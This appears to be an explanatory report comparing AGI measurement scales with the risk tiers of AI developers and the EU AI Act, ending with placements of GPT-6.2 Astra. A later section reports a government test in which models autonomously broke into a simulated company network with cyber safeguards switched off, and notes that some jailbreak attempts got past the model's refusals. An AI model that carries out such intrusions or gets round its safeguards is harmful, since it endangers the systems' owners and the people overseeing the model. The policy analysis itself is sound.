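OpenAI's scale became public in July 2024, after the company presented it to employees at a meeting. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes five levels:

1. AI can hold a conversation.
2. AI can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. AI can take actions on a user's behalf.
4. AI can help to invent things.
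5. AI can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI executives reportedly told employees that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

Goldman's main criticism was that AGI doesn't appear on the scale, although OpenAI exists to build it. AGI might be Level 4, Level 5 or something beyond. The omission mattered commercially because OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and at the time Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

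Going by these short descriptions, OpenAI had reached Level 3 by late 2026 and had a strong case for Level 4. Level 5 is harder to judge. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did what might have taken a research institute decades, but an institute also has to choose its projects, raise money and answer for its mistakes. It is unclear from the descriptions how much of this counts as the work of an organisation.

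In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about history rather than a measurement. Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the beginning of an era, a claim that is very hard to check against either company's levels. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, likewise observes that AGI was once a technical term, but its meaning has since slipped.

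### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such claims with a number. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on more than a century of testing research. The theory underlies most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals.

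"A Definition of AGI" divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, and splits each domain into smaller abilities. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), understanding what other people know (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%). A tester gives the system tasks for each ability and adds up the points. GPT-5 scored 7% out of a possible 10% for reasoning, with half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

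| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

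GPT-5 could do calculus, but it scored zero for storing memories and couldn't reliably remember what a user had told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cover up such gaps with workarounds. For example, a system can reread a huge amount of text in every conversation instead of remembering it, or search the web instead of recalling facts. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality.

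Anyone with access to a system can grade it, which makes the score more open than a company's rating of itself. But different graders may reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. The examples are also in English and reflect particular cultures.

The most serious criticism, made in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is that averaging lets exceptional strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store memories, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

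Other formulas also have problems. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero whenever any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, despite the considerable progress between them. The full list of scores is more informative than any single number.

In August 2026, the official website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any of that year's models.

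### Google DeepMind's newer approach

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris, Dafoe and other contributors to *Levels of AGI* published a more detailed way to measure progress. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full range of human thought or compare AI with people rigorously enough.

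They also use ten categories. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech, text and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and "executive functions" such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testing has three stages:

1. The AI system does a wide range of private tasks, which an independent body checks.
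2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Researchers work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each category.

The resulting profile has ten percentiles and no overall score. A system below the human median in even one category would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further evidence before drawing conclusions.

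The percentiles don't mean the same as those in *Levels of AGI*, because the sample represents all adults with at least a secondary education, not just people with the relevant skill. Suppose one adult in 50 can read Japanese, and an AI system reads it better than everyone except them. The system would outperform 98% of the general sample but none of the people who can read Japanese.

Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on tools. They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date shows that it can search, not that it can remember. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools. Testing the whole system makes more sense for predicting effects on society, since a client, for example, rarely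 cares whether a lawyer remembered a case or looked it up.

Burnell and colleagues profiled only imaginary systems. They said that good tests were still lacking for learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking, and that they were working with academics to create such tests.

### What each scale can rate

All four capability scales rate systems or groups of systems, while the levels of impact can rate anything from a single application to the whole field of AI.

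| Scale | What it measures | Can someone rate a system before release? | What it says about risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Levels of AGI* | Performance compared with skilled adults, and generality | Yes in principle, but there is no agreed test | Links risks to ability and autonomy |
| OpenAI's five levels | The kind of work AI can do | Yes, but the reported descriptions are very short | Nothing in the reported descriptions |
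| *A Definition of AGI* | Mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes, by anyone with access | Defines dangerous kinds of AI separately from the score |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Percentiles in ten mental abilities | Yes, once the tests exist | Recommends separate tests of behaviour and real use |
| Levels of impact | Irreversibility, breadth and extremity of social change | Only by forecasting | A large change may be good or bad |

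Morris and colleagues, like Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, classify AI by its potential, but the two groups mean different things by the word. For Morris and colleagues, a system has the potential to do a job if it can do the job in a laboratory test, even if the law forbids using it for that job. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean the potential to change society, which a laboratory cannot test because it also depends on prices, laws, politics and what other people invent.

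An AI system's potential to do a job can differ from its performance in practice. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent for most users, who found it hard to write good instructions. Some people paid for instructions written by others.

A system's level on a capability scale is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Morris and colleagues expect most risks below the Expert level to come from what people do with AI. They associate Expert AGI with job losses, and Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence with existential risk. But they say reaching the Expert level would reduce some risks, such as mistakes in carrying out tasks. The order in which a system acquires skills matters too, since one that learned chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning could be particularly dangerous.

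Hendrycks and colleagues name several dangerous or economically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. For instance, "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Replacement AI" could do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. A system with an AGI score of 50% could qualify as Pandemic AI if its strengths included the skills needed to make such a pathogen.

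Neither the capability scores nor the levels of impact measure what a system tends to do. Two models with identical abilities could differ greatly in how likely they are to deceive a user or take risks. Burnell and colleagues therefore call for separate tests of such tendencies, along with trials of the actual tasks a system will perform.

### Exceptional ability with little economic effect

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 5, Superhuman Narrow AI, because it does this better than the world's top scientists.

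AlphaFold's position on the other capability scales is much less clear. It would score close to 0% under *A Definition of AGI* because it can't read a story, follow a conversation or do algebra. OpenAI's levels assume that abilities arrive in a certain order, but AlphaFold can help scientists invent drugs, which fits Level 4, even though it can't hold a conversation, which is Level 1.

AlphaFold has not visibly changed economic growth. Knowing a protein's shape helps early in drug development, but chemists still have to find a molecule that works, and trials can take years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that even general AI won't change society unless it also has the other features of a general purpose technology. That helps explain why a narrow system can be superhuman without changing very much.

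AlphaFold's Superhuman rating is accurate but gives almost no indication of how soon patients will benefit. The levels of impact have the opposite weakness, because someone who looked only for changes in society would miss AlphaFold's ability until the drugs arrived. Assessing its potential impact instead would require forecasting how the whole pharmaceutical industry would use it.

A major advance towards automated research could also leave the score in *A Definition of AGI* unchanged. The paper tests mathematics through arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so GPT-5 already had full marks in that domain in 2025. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, could not have scored any higher. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately because they wanted to measure what well-educated people can commonly do.

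Profit is no better as a measure of ability. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a technology can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

### Modest ability with a large effect on society

Suppose a video service uses a simple program to choose what each viewer sees next, based on how long it predicts they will watch. A friend who knew the viewer well could choose better, and the program can't converse, plan or write. But 40 million voters use the service every day, and the program has learned to recommend political videos that make them angry, because angry people keep watching.

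If this leads one voter in 200, or 200,000 people, to switch from one large party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by 400,000 votes, which could easily decide an election. If the winner then takes control of the courts and the electoral commission, the change could become permanent.

The capability scales would not show this. The program is Competent Narrow AI at best, doesn't reach OpenAI's Level 1, and has an AGI score close to zero. The autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues are more informative. Morris and colleagues give a sophisticated recommender system as an example of AI as a consultant, and list radicalisation and targeted manipulation among the risks at that level. They present these as possible harms, not as evidence that recommender systems have radicalised people.

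Maas gives a real example of the same pattern, citing work that argues existing AI surveillance may already be good enough to contribute to "digital authoritarianism". A camera system that recognises faces no better than an attentive police officer can still watch every street in a city at once, which no police force could afford to do with officers.

The levels of impact are defined by how far a change reaches and whether anyone could undo it, which are the right things to consider here. But the levels don't identify what to fix. A government that classified the video program as transformative would still have to decide whether to change the software, restrict political recommendations or break up the company.

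### Choosing abilities for their likely effects

Todd's solution is to stop arguing about AGI and name the particular abilities that seem most likely to change the world. He likes Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI because it focuses on what matters most and includes systems that aren't general. Its disadvantage, he says, is that it doesn't tell anyone *which* systems will be transformative. He therefore lists AI that can:

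- automate coding
- automate AI research
- do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost
- automate scientific research
- produce what it needs to expand, such as chips, solar panels and software
- do most economically important tasks, including physical ones, more efficiently than people.

People can test for these abilities, but Todd chose each one for its expected effect. He suggests treating AI research as automated if a company's progress would slow down more without AI than without any of its human researchers. He thought AI had none of the six abilities in early 2026.

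This is probably the most useful way to connect the two kinds of scale, but it depends on a theory about what each ability will lead to, and that theory can be wrong. For example, when AI greatly increased the amount of code programmers produced, software releases rose much less. The list also contains only impressive abilities, so it would miss the video program.

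## How do the risk tiers of developers and regulators compare?

AI companies and regulators use their own risk tiers to decide how closely to guard an AI system. For example, a company that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon is supposed to protect that model before releasing it. Nobody is required to act when AI becomes transformative or gains ten points on an AGI score.

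### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic matched levels of AI ability with the precautions each would need, and called the precautions AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set of precautions in place in time.

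An ASL is therefore a set of safeguards, although people often use the term as a label for models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 for, among others, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 meant better security against theft and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions.

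Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful companies stopped while others carried on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists the safety levels in an appendix. The main text covers industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

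This approach is more flexible, since a risk report can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. But it also makes broken promises harder for outsiders to detect. Anthropic (2026) also calls the policy voluntary.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI rates its models in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

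Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

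OpenAI's self-improvement category comes close to measuring impact. Its High threshold, quoted in the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model's effect to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant. The commentary also notes that in April 2025 OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

By August 2026, OpenAI had announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model. It suspended internal development work that lacked new security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*.

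### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind starts from a severe harm and works backwards to the least ability a model would need to cause it. The company calls this a critical capability level. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers models that might learn to undermine human control.

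Researchers at the company test models regularly and set an alert threshold below each critical level so they have time to react. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company's governance bodies review a safety case before the model's release. A safety case is a written argument that precautions have made the risk acceptable. For AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

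A model reaches one of the levels for AI research when people have already used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress is the kind of evidence that would count.

### The EU's risk classes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams are high-risk, so providers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of these duties. Chatbots are in a class with lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no duties for most other software.

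These classes don't suit a model that can do thousands of things, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train one, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

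The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account how many people and businesses use it. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach, so the Act is the closest of these schemes to an impact level.

| Scheme | What triggers a tier | Who decides | What must follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | No single trigger, though the levels survive in an appendix | Anthropic, with some outside review | Risk reports and safeguards |
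| OpenAI | Ability to cause severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Safeguards before release, and during development if Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to cause severe harm, or a measured speed-up of AI research | The company's governance bodies | Stronger security and a safety case |
| EU classes for uses | What people use the system for | Mostly the provider, supervised by national authorities | A ban, safety duties, disclosure or nothing |
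| EU systemic risk | Training computation, or designation | The European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

### An outside check on a Critical rating

Developers' ratings depend heavily on the company's own judgement, so an independent test is valuable. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra (2026)*, the aim was to find out whether a model could break into a network that had passed a security review and had no planted weaknesses.

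Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a smaller, weakly defended network, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called the new result a rapid advance.

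The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model can meet the Critical definition in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

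The institute's result supports a Critical rating because of the new attack, but a single simulated network can't show what a model would do to many real systems.

A setup error weakens the evidence for a complete attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but started with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence about moving through a network but weaker evidence about getting in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

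GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but every run was on the same network, Zero Energy, so the results are better evidence of its success rate there than on networks in general. A model with a true success rate of 78% on Zero Energy would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate there is probably higher than that. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

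The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. The lack of a team matters a great deal for predicting what would happen at a real company, where somebody might notice the attack in the first hour, but less for the rating, because OpenAI's definition doesn't mention avoiding detection.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was right for measuring ability but means the results don't describe the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with tighter safeguards, and offered a more permissive version only to approved security users. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in 12 still got through, so OpenAI also has to watch for people who keep trying.

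OpenAI can release even a model in its highest risk tier. The company rated the model Critical, judged its own safeguards sufficient and put the model on sale. The institute had tested it a week earlier but had no legal power to stop the release.

### Could a law use the levels of impact?

A law requiring a licence for "radically transformative AI" would need to define the term. Maas's review for LawAI lists six criteria for legal definitions of AI, which he takes from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

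The licensing law would cover too much because the levels are based on a system's potential effects. Almost any capable system could change society permanently under a bad enough government, so a cautious developer might apply for a licence for everything. The law would also cover too little. A model that could help a terrorist kill 10,000 people might leave most of society as it was, and software that unfairly rejects women for jobs doesn't count as transformative.

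The law wouldn't be precise either, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't say how far the measures of human progress must move. Two honest companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions about whether they needed a licence.

It would be easier to understand, because most people have some idea of what electricity and the industrial revolution did. But Maas points out that many courts interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. A judge might well decide that "transformative" covers any AI that greatly changes an industry, which is close to the misunderstanding Muehlhauser complained about.

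The biggest problem with the levels of impact is practicability. A developer has to know whether it needs a licence before it trains or releases a model, and a regulator can't assess a social change before it happens. Maas mentions another proposed criterion, that people should be able to tell in advance whether a definition covers a given model. The levels of impact almost inevitably fail this test because they depend on how society later changes.

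These definitions are strongest on flexibility. The comparison with the industrial revolution would still make sense if developers abandoned language models, and it sets no numerical threshold that better chips could make obsolete.

### Why measurable thresholds fail too

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it initially defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. This definition was precise and easy to check, but computers improved so quickly that the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Maas writes that the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries, and may have harmed national security by holding back the American computer industry.

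A computer at the original limit would need about 1.6 billion years to perform the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's threshold. The EU's number could become outdated in much the same way. As more developers can afford that much computation, the threshold will cover models that are no longer unusual. It will also miss some capable models as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take only about a ninth as many in 2026, and the law would no longer presume that the new model posed systemic risk.

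The Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models, which helps, but officials still have to notice when the threshold has stopped working. The American government could also update its threshold, but it kept falling behind.

Rules defined in words can fail just as rules defined in numbers can. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without completing an orbit. Maas calls such failures "governance misspecification". Lawmakers pick something easy to identify as a stand-in for the harm they want to prevent, and the stand-in stops matching the harm.

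Tests of dangerous abilities indicate risk better than computation does because they measure something closer to the harm. But they cost more, and a developer can run them only once it has a model to test. A sensible law could use computation to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide which precautions those models need.

### What danger tiers leave out

OpenAI adds a category to its framework only if the possible harm meets several conditions, including that it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes most structural harm, which builds up gradually. For example, if firms hire slightly fewer beginners each year, the damage is not immediate, and employers could in principle start hiring again.

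Danger tiers also apply to one model at a time. Suppose 40 companies each release an assistant that passes every safety test, and employers use these assistants to replace junior lawyers, accountants and programmers. In 20 years, senior ones may be in short supply. No single company would have caused the shortage, and better safeguards on any one model wouldn't have prevented it.

Political influence is a borderline case. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations, while Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation. The EU's rules on how AI is used cover some slower harms, such as biased hiring software. These rules make each employer's system fairer, but they don't limit how many people lose their jobs to such systems.

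It would be unfair to blame developers for all of these risks. A company can stop its model from helping an attacker, but running a country's schools and tax system is the government's job. The levels of impact are much more useful for planning than for licensing because governments can plan for a change without identifying which model will cause it.

For example, a finance ministry could use them to test its budget. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 24. Now suppose AI makes the economy 8.3% larger, as in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but workers' share falls to 45%. The government collects only about 23.6, although the country is richer. Officials could prepare for this without knowing whether OpenAI or Google would build the AI, and could run the same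 exercise for a radical change.

The levels could also help keep legal thresholds up to date. If a regulator is concerned about a permanent change to most of society, it can check every year whether its threshold still covers the systems most likely to cause one. If American officials had reviewed their export controls this way, they might have asked whether counting operations was still the right approach, as well as whether the threshold was too low.

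### GPT-6.2 Astra on every scale

OpenAI assessed its newest models against its own thresholds in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra is High for self-improvement. In the table, "official" means that the scale's owner has published a rating, "inferred" means that the placement follows from other evidence, and "impossible" means that nobody could make a meaningful placement in late 2026.

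| Scale | Where GPT-6.2 Astra stands | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of impact | Probably transformative in potential, with radical potential not shown | Inferred |
| Karnofsky's detailed definition | Not shown to meet any of the three conditions | Inferred |
| Cotra's and Davidson's growth thresholds | None, since nobody can isolate one model's effect on world growth | Impossible |
| *Levels of AGI*, performance | Probably Competent | Inferred |
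| *Levels of AGI*, autonomy | Agent in the Zero Energy test, Consultant when it answers questions | Inferred |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees of generality | One of the higher degrees | Inferred |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 3, with a case for Level 4 | Inferred |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably above GPT-5's 57% | Inferred |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | None, since good tests for several abilities were still lacking | Impossible |
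| Todd's six abilities | Perhaps automated coding, but not automated AI research | Inferred |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Below it | Inferred |
| OpenAI's danger tiers | Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, High for self-improvement | Official |
| Anthropic's safety levels | Would probably have needed at least ASL-3 under the 2025 policy | Inferred |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Probably at the critical level for cyberattacks | Inferred |
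| EU classes for uses | None until somebody chooses a use, such as hiring | Impossible |
| EU systemic risk | Almost certainly above the computing threshold | Inferred |

The only official ratings are OpenAI's danger tiers. OpenAI needed them to decide which safeguards to apply, whereas releasing a model doesn't require an AGI score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply their schemes to their own models, so the placements on their scales rely on similarities between the companies' thresholds. The High rating for self-improvement also helps place the model on Todd's list, because OpenAI reserves its Critical tier for a model that could fully automate AI research.

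Some of the differences arise because the scales measure different things. GPT-6.2 Astra can be an Agent in one session and a Consultant in another because its level of autonomy depends on the user. It can be rated Critical in cybersecurity but only Competent overall because its general rating on *Levels of AGI* depends on much more than cybersecurity skill.

The model can also be rated Critical while its place on the levels of impact is uncertain because an attack requires less cooperation than broad change does. One person with a stolen copy and a few hundred dollars could attack a company immediately, without anyone's permission, but thousands of hospitals would have to cooperate for the model to change medicine as much as electricity did.
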